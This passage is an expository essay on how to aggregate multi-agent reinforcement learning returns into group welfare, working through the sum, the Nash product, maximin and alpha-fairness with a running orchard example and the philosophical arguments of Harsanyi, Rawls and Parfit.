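# Measuring the welfare of a group of agents: total return, inequality and other ways to combine individual outcomes

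## Individual returns and what it means to optimise for a whole group

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs, called agents, learn at the same time in one environment, and each usually has its own rewards. At the end of a run, the designer has a list of scores, one per agent. Economists and philosophers studied how to compare such lists long before anyone trained an agent. In 1938 the economist Abram Bergson named the standard tool, the social welfare function, which is a rule for judging how well a group is doing from how well each member is doing. Formally, at least, the same rule can apply to households, patients or programs.

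### One agent has a score, a group has a list of scores

The apple example comes from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), in which learning agents share a grid with patches of apples and each agent is rewarded for the apples it collects. Apples grow back faster when there are more uneaten apples nearby. A patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode (one run of the game, here 1,000 steps) ends and the map resets. So each agent gains by harvesting fast, but the group gains if everyone leaves some apples uneaten. Agents can also fire a beam that takes another agent out of play for 25 steps.

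At each step $t$, agent $i$ sees the part of the map around it, picks an action and receives a reward $r_{i,t}$. Its policy is the rule by which it picks: for every observation, a probability for each available action. Its return is everything it collects over the episode,

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}.$$

Many papers discount later rewards. For example, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. Returns also vary from episode to episode, because policies and environments involve chance, and it matters a good deal whether we judge by the average return or by the returns that actually occurred. For now, we treat every return as a fixed number.

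With a single agent, the return is the score, and a policy with a higher return is a better policy. (Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on the map learns to harvest sustainably, since it bears the whole loss from stripping a patch.) With $N$ agents, the score is a vector, $R = (R_1, \dots, R_N)$, and two vectors can't always be ranked, because one policy can be better for agent 1 and worse for agent 2. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) consider a learner that serves several objectives or users at once, where the mathematics is the same. They point out that vectors of returns order the policies only partially, and that a complete ranking requires additional information about priorities. Perolat and colleagues hold that no single number can adequately track the state of a group like the one in their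 apple game.

### Four policies and several ways to rank them

A welfare function $W(R_1, \dots, R_N)$ combines the agents' returns into one number, or at least ranks the possible vectors of returns. Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, defines it as a rule for ranking vectors in which each entry represents one person's lifetime well-being. Replacing well-being with returns assumes that a return measures how well an agent fares, on a scale that means the same for every agent. That assumption is open to dispute, but we can start the arithmetic without settling it.

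Suppose three agents share an orchard and a designer can choose among four policies. "Policy" here means a joint policy, which gives each agent one rule of behaviour. The numbers are invented, and the rest of the discussion uses them.

| Policy | Returns of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest return | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 9, 3) | 42 | 810 | 3 | 0.43 |
| B | (16, 12, 8) | 36 | 1,536 | 8 | 0.15 |
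| C | (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| D | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | 64 | 4 | 0 |

A could describe an orchard in which agent 1 holds the best patch and keeps the others off it. Perolat and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the rest. D could describe an orchard in which all three agents strip the trees early and then have nothing left to harvest.

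A has the highest collective return (a sum of 42), B the highest Nash product (1,536) and C the highest minimum (10), which is the maximin criterion. A designer who adopts one of these criteria therefore also chooses among A, B and C. Values can be compared only within a column, so B's product of 1,536 does not represent more welfare than A's sum of 42. Replacing each product with its logarithm would change every entry in that column but still rank B first.

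Unlike the other columns, the last column gives an index of inequality, the Gini coefficient. It is computed from the gaps between returns and is 0 when all returns are equal. It is therefore 0 for both C and D, although every agent's return is two and a half times as large in C. We can't choose between these two policies using the Gini coefficient alone.

The other three columns can agree. If there is only one agent, the sum, the product and the minimum all equal that agent's return. In a common-payoff game, all agents always receive the same reward, so if each of three agents has return $x$, the sum is $3x$, the product is $x^3$ and the minimum is $x$. For positive $x$, all of these rise and fall together. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is why researchers studying fully cooperative agents can state their objective unambiguously.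 Coordination is still hard in that setting, because agents that choose separately have to settle on the same one of several equally good joint plans.

Incentive problems are also easy to mistake for aggregation problems. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Self-interested players end at (1, 1), even though (3, 3) has the highest sum, product and minimum of all the outcomes. Since (3, 3) is best for the pair under all three welfare functions, the difficulty is getting the players to reach it. The orchard table poses an aggregation problem instead, because the designer can implement any of the four policies and the difficulty is deciding which one to choose.

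### Who does the optimising

That designer is an example of a controller: whoever or whatever chooses policies, rules or allocations so as to raise a welfare function. Economists more often say "planner". A controller may have complete command of the agents. Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem as

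$$\max_{\theta} \; W\big(J_1(\theta), \dots, J_D(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of all the agents' policies together and $J_k(\theta)$ is the expected discounted return of user $k$. They say "user" on purpose. In a network of learning traffic lights the agents are the lights, and the people whose waiting times count are the drivers. The agents who act and the individuals whose returns go into $W$ need not be the same, though in the orchard they are.

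Other controllers influence agents less directly. In *The AI Economist* (2020), a planner sets one tax schedule for a simulated economy. It can change what agents earn from their actions but cannot choose those actions for them. It adjusts the taxes to raise a welfare function that multiplies equality by productivity. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), a planner gives human players shares of a common pool each round. Each player decides how much to pay back and keeps the rest, and the pool depends on these repayments. A person can write the allocation rule, or a reinforcement learner can discover one.

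### Judging a group and steering it

The same formula can be used as a metric, to score what a group did, or as an objective that somebody tries to increase by training the agents or setting the rules.

In the apple game, the group measures played no part in training. Each agent learned from its own apples, and the researchers computed efficiency (their name for collective return, averaged over time), equality, sustainability and peace afterwards. Changes in efficiency were therefore a side effect of individual learning. Efficiency began close to its peak, while the agents were still moving more or less at random. Then they learned to harvest well, the apples ran out in every episode, and at the low point the agents collected less than half of what they had collected at the start. Efficiency recovered once they learned to knock one another out of play, which left fewer agents harvesting.

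Xu and colleagues do the opposite and build a welfare function into each agent's learning objective. Agent $i$ maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus $\alpha$ times the sum of the logarithms of everyone else's. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish. With $\alpha = 1$ all the agents maximise the same quantity, the logarithm of the Nash product of their expected returns, so the game becomes a common-payoff game of the kind described above. The designer still has to decide how to weigh one agent against another, and does so by choosing the logarithm.

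In practice, the line between evaluating a group and optimising for it is less firm, because researchers also use evaluation metrics to select agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) give their agents no team reward. Each agent maximises its own objective, which may include a term for how the others are doing, and the researchers then score the runs by collective return, the lowest agent's return and a version of Nash welfare. They also chose their learners' settings twice, once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. In Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, which earns no reward, selecting by collective return favoured a learner with access to the other agents' true rewards, while selecting by Nash welfare favoured one that has to estimate them. Neither metric was any agent's objective, but the choice of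 metric still determined which agents the process produced.

### Three tests for a welfare function

Infinitely many formulas could serve as $W$. Economists and machine-learning researchers often use the same three conditions to narrow the choice.

Under the **Pareto principle**, one policy is better than another if it gives some agent more and no agent less. In symbols, if $R_i \ge R'_i$ for every $i$ and $R_j > R'_j$ for at least one $j$, then $W(R) > W(R')$. Adler calls this Strong Pareto. Zimmer and colleagues call it efficiency, a word the apple-game papers use for the sum of returns. They count it as part of fairness, arguing that without it a policy giving everybody nothing would be as good as one giving everybody 100. In the orchard, B and C both beat D by this test. A does not, even though it yields three and a half times as many apples in total as D, because agent 3 has 3 apples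 under A and 4 under D.

**Anonymity** means that $W$ does not depend on which agent receives which return. If $\sigma$ is any reshuffling of the agents and $R_\sigma$ is the reshuffled vector, then $W(R_\sigma) = W(R)$, so (30, 9, 3) and (3, 30, 9) are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes this symmetry as a requirement of impartiality. It excludes, for example, a weighted sum that always counts agent 1 double, but it allows giving more weight to whichever agent has the least.

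The third condition, **Pigou-Dalton**, goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. It applies when an amount $\Delta > 0$ moves from a better-off agent $i$ to a worse-off agent $j$, so that $R'_i = R_i - \Delta$ and $R'_j = R_j + \Delta$, and every other agent's return stays the same. If the transfer narrows the gap between the two, so that $|R'_i - R'_j| < |R_i - R_j|$, then the new vector must be ranked higher, with $W(R') > W(R)$. For example, moving 5 apples from agent 1 to agent 3 under policy A would give (25, 9, 8), which keeps the total at 42 and narrows the gap between the two agents from 27 to 17. No policy on the designer's list produces that vector, but a welfare function still has to rank it.

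Some versions of the condition, including the encyclopedia's, also require that the transfer not leave the receiver with more than the giver. Given anonymity, this difference doesn't matter. Moving 17 apples from agent 1 to agent 3 would leave them with 13 and 20, while moving 10 would leave them with 20 and 13, the same returns with the agents swapped.

The other difference is how strict the requirement is. Adler and *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) require welfare to rise after such a transfer, while Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, requires only that it not fall. The sum satisfies only the weaker version, because it stays at 42 whoever holds the apples.

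Even together, the three conditions eliminate only policy D in the orchard. The four policies have different totals, so no transfer turns one into another. The sum puts A first, the product puts B first, and the minimum, with ties broken by the second lowest return and so on upwards, puts C first. All three rules satisfy Pareto, anonymity and Sakamoto's version of Pigou-Dalton, though the product does so only when all returns are positive. The strict version of Pigou-Dalton rules out the sum, but A can still come first. Raising each return to the power 0.9 before adding satisfies all three conditions in their strict form and gives A about 31.3, B 28.0 and C 23.8.

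## Maximising the sum of returns

Policy A has the highest welfare in the orchard when the welfare function is the plain sum, $W(R) = R_1 + \dots + R_N$. Adding up people's well-being in the same way is part of utilitarianism, the moral theory that Jeremy Bentham made famous. Utilitarians hold that the size of a gain matters, but not who receives it. Compared with B, policy A gives agent 1 another 14 apples and the other two agents 3 and 5 fewer. If everyone's apples count equally, that is a net gain of 6, so a controller that prefers B has to give agent 1's extra apples less weight. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for all people simply means giving equal weight to their interests (quoted in Chappell and Meissner, 2023, *The Separateness of Persons Objection*).

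That is a reason to treat everyone alike, but not a reason to add returns, because multiplying them also treats everyone alike. According to *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), the classic utilitarians mostly took adding for granted, and the economist John Harsanyi finally argued for it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) starts from choices under risk. The standard theory of these choices, expected utility theory, rests on four axioms about lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Under these axioms, any two lotteries are comparable, the comparisons are transitive, mixing the same third lottery into both in the same proportion doesn't change which is better, and no outcome is so good or so bad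 that any chance of it, however small, decides the ranking. Anyone whose ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms ranks them by the expected value of numbers assigned to the outcomes, called von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If Ann's worst outcome has utility 0 and her best has utility 1, then an outcome with utility 0.7 is as good for her as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

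Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. For each individual, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that individual obeys the axioms.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. The Pareto principle holds for lotteries, judged before chance has done its work, and two lotteries that are equally good for everyone are equally good for society.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann likes apples and Bob likes strawberries. Write $a$ for Ann's utility from an apple, $b$ for Bob's utility from a strawberry, and $U(a, b)$ for society's utility when both get their fruit, with $U(0,0) = 0$ when both get the fruit they like least. Now compare two coin flips. In the first, heads gives both of them the fruit they like and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his worst fruit, and tails gives Bob his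 strawberry and Ann her worst. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry either way, so by premise 3 the two flips are equally good for society. By premise 2, society's expected utility must then be the same for both:

$$\tfrac12 U(a,b) + \tfrac12 U(0,0) = \tfrac12 U(a,0) + \tfrac12 U(0,b), \quad\text{so}\quad U(a,b) = U(a,0) + U(0,b).$$

The apple is as good for Ann as a chance $a$ of her best fruit, and Bob's situation doesn't change, so premise 3 also gives $U(a,0) = a \cdot U(1,0)$. The same reasoning works for Bob. Writing $w_1$ for $U(1,0)$ and $w_2$ for $U(0,1)$, we get

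$$U(a,b) = w_1 a + w_2 b.$$

With more individuals the result is $\sum_i w_i u_i$, a weighted sum of everybody's utilities with positive weights.

The coin flips also show why an egalitarian is likely to reject premise 3. The first flip leaves Ann and Bob both lucky or both unlucky, while the second always leaves one worse off than the other. Under premise 3, society can't take this difference into account.

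The theorem doesn't fix the weights. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which is anonymity applied to levels of well-being. This presupposes that a unit means the same for Ann as for Bob, which is also disputed. Harsanyi had another argument, first published in 1953, with impartiality built in. In it, someone chooses for a group without knowing which member they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If rational, they maximise expected utility, which is the average of the members' utilities. The average and the sum rank everything the same way for a group of fixed size, as Harsanyi (2008) notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. In the orchard, the chooser would expect 14 apples under A, 12 under B, 10 under C and 4 under D.

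### Whether the utilities measure welfare

A sensible chooser might not pick A, because only someone who doesn't mind risk would accept its one-in-three chance of ending up with 3 apples. This is close to the best-known objection to both arguments, which the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark developed. The numbers added up in the theorem describe how to rank lotteries, and the theorem doesn't show that they measure how well off anyone is.

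Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap between utility and well-being with an example. Suppose we can measure well-being independently, and each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Compare an outcome in which two people have 5 units of well-being each with one in which one person has 10 and the other has 0. Total well-being is 10 in both, but total utility is about 4.5 in the first and 3.2 in the second. A society that satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises would therefore prefer the equal outcome. This makes it prioritarian about well-being rather than utilitarian, because it gives a gain more weight the worse off the recipient is. The theorem thus implies that society should add up well-being if a gamble on it is as good for a person as getting the average for certain, but should favour those with less if the certain average is better.

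Weymark had a slightly different objection, that the straight-line form comes from an arbitrary choice of scale. Any increasing transformation of Ann's utilities orders her lotteries just as well as the original numbers, as long as the utility of a lottery doesn't have to be an expected value. After such a transformation, society's utility is no longer a plain sum of individual numbers.

The objection has two main, opposing replies. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, denies that there was an independent scale of well-being that Harsanyi failed to capture. She compares "well-being" to "big". Everyone can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Similarly, she suggests, people before decision theory could say which life was better for someone, but "twice as much better" had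 no settled meaning. Harsanyi supplied one, and under that meaning the sum is the right measure. Greaves calls her case for this reading of "well-being" sketchy, and she accepts that the theorem yields only a weighted sum.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, grant Sen's independent scale of welfare. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare on that scale, and they assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the extended ranking is also a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Under some technical conditions, a single ranking can be a sum in both sets of numbers only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their utility, so the two scales agree. The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on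 the extension assumption. That assumption is false in the square-root example, and anyone who thinks people may reasonably be cautious about their own well-being has no reason to grant it.

In one respect, the theorem fits learning agents better than it fits people. An agent that maximises expected return treats 10 apples for certain and an even chance of 20 or none as equally good, so its return is already a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for that objective. A designer who takes this objective to measure what is good for the agent, and who accepts the other premises, has to rank policies by a weighted sum of returns. Sen's question then becomes a question about the reward function. For example, a reward that subtracts one point per minute of waiting at a traffic light may misdescribe drivers who hardly notice the first minute and are furious by the tenth.

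### Why the sum is easy to optimise

Engineers have a less philosophical reason to like the sum. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the agents' returns depend on one another. So

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_t\Big], \qquad g_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{i,t}.$$

The right-hand side is the objective of a single learner that receives the reward $g_t$ at each step and picks everyone's actions at once. Every standard method for planning and learning with one agent therefore applies. In particular, the best value obtainable from a state $s$ satisfies the usual recursive equation

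$$V(s) = \max_{\mathbf{a}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\, g(s,\mathbf{a}) + \gamma V(s') \,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ lists one action per agent and $s'$ is the next state. The apples that each agent has collected so far appear nowhere in it.

Other welfare functions don't have this property. Suppose three agents hold 30, 9 and 3 apples, and either agent 1 or agent 3 could pick the last one. The sum is 43 either way, but the product is 837 (31 × 9 × 3) if agent 1 picks it and 1,080 (30 × 9 × 4) if agent 3 does. A controller that maximises the product therefore has to keep track of what each agent holds. Maximising the product also requires a choice between the product of expected returns and the expected product, which are different quantities, whereas the sum of expected returns equals the expected sum.

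However, the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ can take a very large number of values. The apple games in Hughes, Leibo and colleagues' *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) have five agents with eight to ten actions each. A single learner that treated every combination as a separate action would have to choose among at least $8^5 = 32{,}768$ actions at every step. This is one reason why designers often give each agent its own policy and the same team reward, although this arrangement has its own problems.

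### Who ends up with the returns

The sum ignores how returns are divided among the agents, which its best-known critic, John Rawls, considered a moral defect. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he wrote that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can sensibly accept a small pain now for a larger benefit later, as when we go to the dentist. On Rawls's account, utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society. But when the orchard moves from B to A, agents 2 and 3 lose 8 apples between them without compensation, while agent 1 gains 14. Robert Nozick likewise objected to using one person for another's benefit.

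Chappell and Meissner reply that this requirement is too strict. If a loss were acceptable only when the loser gets something back, it would be wrong to tax the rich to help the poor, and Rawls's own theory would fail the requirement. They also deny that a utilitarian must regard people as interchangeable containers of welfare. One can value Ann's happiness and Bob's as two separate goods, regret the loss of either, and still have to weigh them against each other.

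They also borrow an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit against refusing to add up small benefits. On one such view, giving one person another year of life is better than giving any number of other people another minute each. If a community of just over a million people follows this principle once for each member, everyone gains a year. If it gave everyone else the extra minute each time instead, everyone would gain about two years, so following the principle repeatedly leaves everyone worse off. I find it hard to see how the principle could be justified as a policy that someone must apply millions of times, but the argument supports adding up benefits in general, not the unweighted sum in particular. Parfit himself thought that benefits to the worse off should get extra weight.

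The more practical reply is that the sum does depend on how goods are distributed, provided we add up benefits and not the goods themselves. Greaves calls it a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this effect diminishing marginal utility. Suppose the benefit an agent gets from its apples is the square root of the number it has. Then the sum of benefits is 10.2 for A, 10.3 for B, 9.5 for C and 6.0 for D, so the utilitarian chooses B.

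Someone could reach those same four numbers for quite another reason. Imagine two designers:

| | First designer | Second designer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to an agent from $x$ apples | $\sqrt{x}$ | $x$ |
| Welfare function | sum of benefits | sum of square roots of benefits |
| Choice in the orchard, where the entries are apples | B | B |
| For one agent: 10 apples for certain, or an even chance of 20 or none | the certain 10 (3.2 against 2.2) | equally good |
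| Choice if the entries were already benefits | A | B |

The first designer's curve describes how much agents benefit from apples, and the welfare function adds up those benefits. The second designer's curve expresses a moral judgement about whose gains matter more. Both designers choose the same policy in the orchard, but they differ in the last two rows. The last row matters most in practice, because a designer who puts diminishing benefits into the reward function and then applies a curved welfare function has corrected for the same thing twice, unless the second correction is a deliberate moral choice.

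The reply is also limited because it favours equality only among agents who benefit in similar ways. For example, two agents might share 10 apples, where $x$ apples give the first a benefit of $\sqrt{x}$ and the second a benefit of $2\sqrt{x}$. The sum of benefits is highest when the first gets 2 apples and the second gets 8, so the agent who benefits less from a given number of apples also gets fewer of them. The second designer's welfare function, applied to the same benefits, would give the first agent about 3.9 apples and the second about 6.1.

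Summing the square roots of the agents' returns loses some of the technical convenience of summing the returns themselves. Square roots don't add up across apples, so an apple's value depends on how many its owner already has. An agent's first apple adds 1 to its benefit, while its tenth adds only 0.16. The controller can still use single-agent methods, but it has to keep every agent's running total as part of the state, as it would when maximising the product.

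### Training every agent on the team's reward

Training often goes wrong when each agent has a separate policy and receives the team reward, even though every agent's objective is then the collective return.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, define the shared reward of a team of $n$ as the average of its members' rewards,

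$$TR_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{team}} r_j .$$

Agent $i$ has to work out from this number whether its last action was good, although most of the number comes from what other agents did. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. For a rough calculation of how it scales, suppose a better action would raise the agent's own return by $\delta$, and each agent's return fluctuates independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent must detect $\delta$ against noise of size $\sigma$ if it learns from its own return, but against noise of size $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ if it learns from the sum. Dividing the sum by $n$ doesn't help, because it shrinks $\delta$ and the noise by the same factor. With 25 agents the noise is five times as large, and the agent needs about 25 times as many episodes to be equally sure.

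Radke and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of information, because an agent can't learn if its reward is much the same whatever it does. In their extreme example, one action earns a reward and all others earn nothing. If that reward is instead spread evenly over all the actions, it gives the agent no information to learn from.

Some sharing still helps. In Radke and colleagues' small test environment, one location gives a reward only after an agent has visited another location. An agent that learns only from its own rewards gets nothing for making that first visit. An agent in a team of $n$ gets at least $1/n$ of the reward if a teammate is collecting at the time, so it can learn that the visit is worth making. Cleaning the river in Clean Up is a similar task. When Hughes and colleagues checked that the game poses a dilemma, they added a small group reward to get agents to clean.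 Radke and colleagues conclude that larger teams help up to a point, after which the blurred signal outweighs the benefit and smaller teams can produce more for the whole population.

The best-known symptom is the "lazy agent", which learns to do little or nothing. This can happen because an agent that behaves badly still receives reward when its teammates behave well, so training reinforces whatever it was doing. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another way it can happen. After one agent learns something useful, a second agent that tries new actions tends to get in the way and lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to keep still. Hughes and colleagues cite lazy agents as the reason naively optimising the group's reward doesn't solve their games.

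This kind of laziness differs from free-riding in a social dilemma, where a selfish agent gains by leaving others to clean the river. A lazy agent with a team reward would raise its own score by helping, but it hasn't learned this. The problem is therefore a drawback of using the sum to train separate learners, not of using it to judge the group.

Some methods keep the same objective but give each agent a reward that better reflects its own contribution. If $G$ is the team's outcome and $G_{-i}$ is what the outcome would have been without agent $i$, the designer can reward agent $i$ with the difference, $G - G_{-i}$. Agent $i$ cannot affect $G_{-i}$, so it can increase its reward only by increasing $G$, and the subtraction removes much of its teammates' contribution. The designer has to estimate $G_{-i}$, because the outcome without agent $i$ was never observed.

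*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems together, one thinking and the other writing the solution. Explicit credit often gave better results than a shared reward, though the gains varied with the model and the dataset. Shared rewards are still in use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several methods that send one team outcome to every participating model, and notes that one of them does not directly address free-riding.

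## Giving more weight to agents with less, from the Nash product to maximin

The square root, which the second designer used to give more weight to agents with less, belongs to a family of welfare functions with a single parameter, $\alpha \ge 0$:

$$W_\alpha(R) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{i} \frac{R_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \ne 1,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_i \ln R_i & \text{if } \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

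Network engineers call this family alpha-fairness, and economists usually call it isoelastic. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain sum, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives twice the sum of the square roots. At $\alpha = 1$ the first line would divide by zero, so the definition uses the logarithm instead. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so $\alpha = 1$ ranks policies by the Nash product. Above 1, every value of $W_\alpha$ is negative, and values closer to zero are better. For any two lists of positive returns, every large enough $\alpha$ ranks them as leximin does, by the lowest return first, then by the second lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on.

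### The orchard at different values of alpha

The raw values of $W_\alpha$ are hard to read, because their units change with $\alpha$. The power mean gives the same ranking in apples:

$$M_\alpha(R) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

with the geometric mean, $(R_1 \cdots R_N)^{1/N}$, at $\alpha = 1$. It is the return that would be exactly as good as the actual list if every agent received it.

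| $\alpha$ | A (30, 9, 3) | B (16, 12, 8) | C (10, 10, 10) | D (4, 4, 4) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 14.0 | 12.0 | 10 | 4 | A |
| 0.4 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 10 | 4 | A |
| 0.5 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10 | 4 | B |
| 1 (Nash product) | 9.3 | 11.5 | 10 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 6.3 | 11.1 | 10 | 4 | B |
| 4 | 4.3 | 10.3 | 10 | 4 | B |
| 5 | 3.9 | 9.9 | 10 | 4 | C |
| no limit (minimum) | 3 | 8 | 10 | 4 | C |

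The choice changes from A to B at an $\alpha$ of about 0.46 and from B to C at about 4.8. By $\alpha = 5$, A also ranks below D, which yields less than a third as many apples as A.

The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same mean to measure inequality. The Atkinson index is the share of the average return that inequality wastes, judged at a given $\alpha$:

$$I_\alpha(R) = 1 - \frac{M_\alpha(R)}{\bar R}, \qquad \bar R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i R_i .$$

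At $\alpha = 1$, the index $I_\alpha$ is 0.33 for A and 0.04 for B. So a designer with $\alpha = 1$ considers A's 42 apples only as good as 28 split equally. Like the Gini coefficient, the index is 0 for both C and D. But multiplying the average return by $1 - I_\alpha$ gives the power mean, which differs between C and D.

We use powers rather than other curves that flatten out as returns grow because they keep the ranking the same when we multiply every return by the same positive number, for example to count kilograms instead of apples. Among continuous welfare functions that add up one term per agent, treat all agents alike and rise with every return, only those built from powers or the logarithm have this property.

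### Priority for the worse off

The best-known moral case for a curve of this kind is Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1995), a lecture he first gave in 1991. His Priority View is that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". In symbols, welfare is $\sum_i g(R_i)$, where $g$ always increases with return, but more slowly at higher returns. Every member of the alpha family with $\alpha > 0$ has this form, except the maximin limit.

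The Priority View resembles the utilitarian argument from diminishing marginal utility, but Parfit separates the two. The utilitarian argument depends on people generally benefiting more from extra resources when they have less, which has exceptions. The Priority View gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off even when they are harder to help. In the earlier example, two agents share 10 apples, and the second benefits twice as much as the first from any given number. If we apply the alpha family to their benefits, the first agent's share rises from 2 apples under the sum to 5 at $\alpha = 1$ and 8 in the limit, where maximin exactly reverses the utilitarian division.

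Parfit also denies that the view is about equality. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, how much a benefit matters depends on how little the recipient has, whatever anyone else has. In the formula, raising agent 3 from 3 apples to 4 adds $g(4) - g(3)$ whether agent 1 holds 30 apples or none. So a prioritarian sees nothing good in a loss that only brings the better off down to everyone else's level, whereas someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must see some good in it.

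The philosopher David McCarthy defends the idea that benefits to the worse off matter more, but argues that the Priority View fails on ethical and conceptual grounds. He notes that early discussions mostly left out risk. That omission matters because of the scale problem Sen raised against Harsanyi. If we measure an agent's welfare by how it ranks lotteries, the curve $g$ has to represent something beyond the agent's caution. The Priority View therefore needs a scale of benefit that we can fix before applying the curve.

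### The Nash product

Parfit's argument supports a curve without saying which one. Several arguments single out the logarithm, and the oldest is about bargaining. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* traces the product to the solution that John Nash gave in 1950. Two parties can agree on any point in a convex set of utility pairs, where "convex" means that they can also agree to randomise between two points. If they fail to agree, they get the disagreement point $(d_1, d_2)$. Nash asked for a rule with four properties:

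- No available point is better for both parties than the chosen one.
- If the situation is symmetric, both parties get the same.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing options that the parties didn't choose doesn't change their choice.

Only one rule has all of these properties, and it maximises $(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2)$.

The proof starts by choosing zeros and units so that the disagreement point is $(0,0)$ and the point with the highest product is $(1,1)$. No available point can lie above the line $u_1 + u_2 = 2$, because moving a little way from $(1,1)$ towards such a point would raise the product. The set can therefore be enlarged to a symmetric one that still lies on or below the line. By symmetry and efficiency, the rule must choose $(1,1)$ from the larger set. Removing options other than $(1,1)$ gives back the original set, so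 the rule chooses $(1,1)$ there too.

Nash's axioms describe an agreement between two self-interested parties, so they don't obviously justify using the product to measure how well a group is doing. In 1979 Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura gave axioms for the product as a welfare function, with each person's gain measured from a fixed state that is among the worst for everyone. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this result to policies. They require the Pareto principle, anonymity, continuity, and that the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio between each agent's expected returns under the two. They prove that any measure that meets these four conditions ranks policies exactly as the Nash product does, provided that at least four actions are available in each state.

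The ratio condition does most of the work. Suppose the designer starts paying agent 3 three points per apple, while the others still get one:

| Policy | Returns in points | Sum | Lowest return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (30, 9, 9) | 48 | 9 | 2,430 |
| B | (16, 12, 24) | 52 | 12 | 4,608 |
| C | (10, 10, 30) | 50 | 10 | 3,000 |

Each agent still gets the same number of apples under each policy, but B now has the highest sum instead of A, and the highest minimum instead of C. The product triples for every policy, so B still has the highest product. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* points out that designers who use the product don't have to tune the relative scales of the agents' rewards. The drawback is that differences in scale don't affect the ranking even when they are meaningful. If agent 3 really does benefit three times as much from each apple,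 a utilitarian will want that to count. Whether a designer can know this depends on how far returns are comparable between agents.

The mathematician Frank Kelly arrived at the same formula in the late 1990s while studying how to divide the capacity of communication networks. He called an allocation $R$ proportionally fair if no feasible alternative $R'$ gives a positive total of percentage changes:

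$$\sum_i \frac{R'_i - R_i}{R_i} \le 0 .$$

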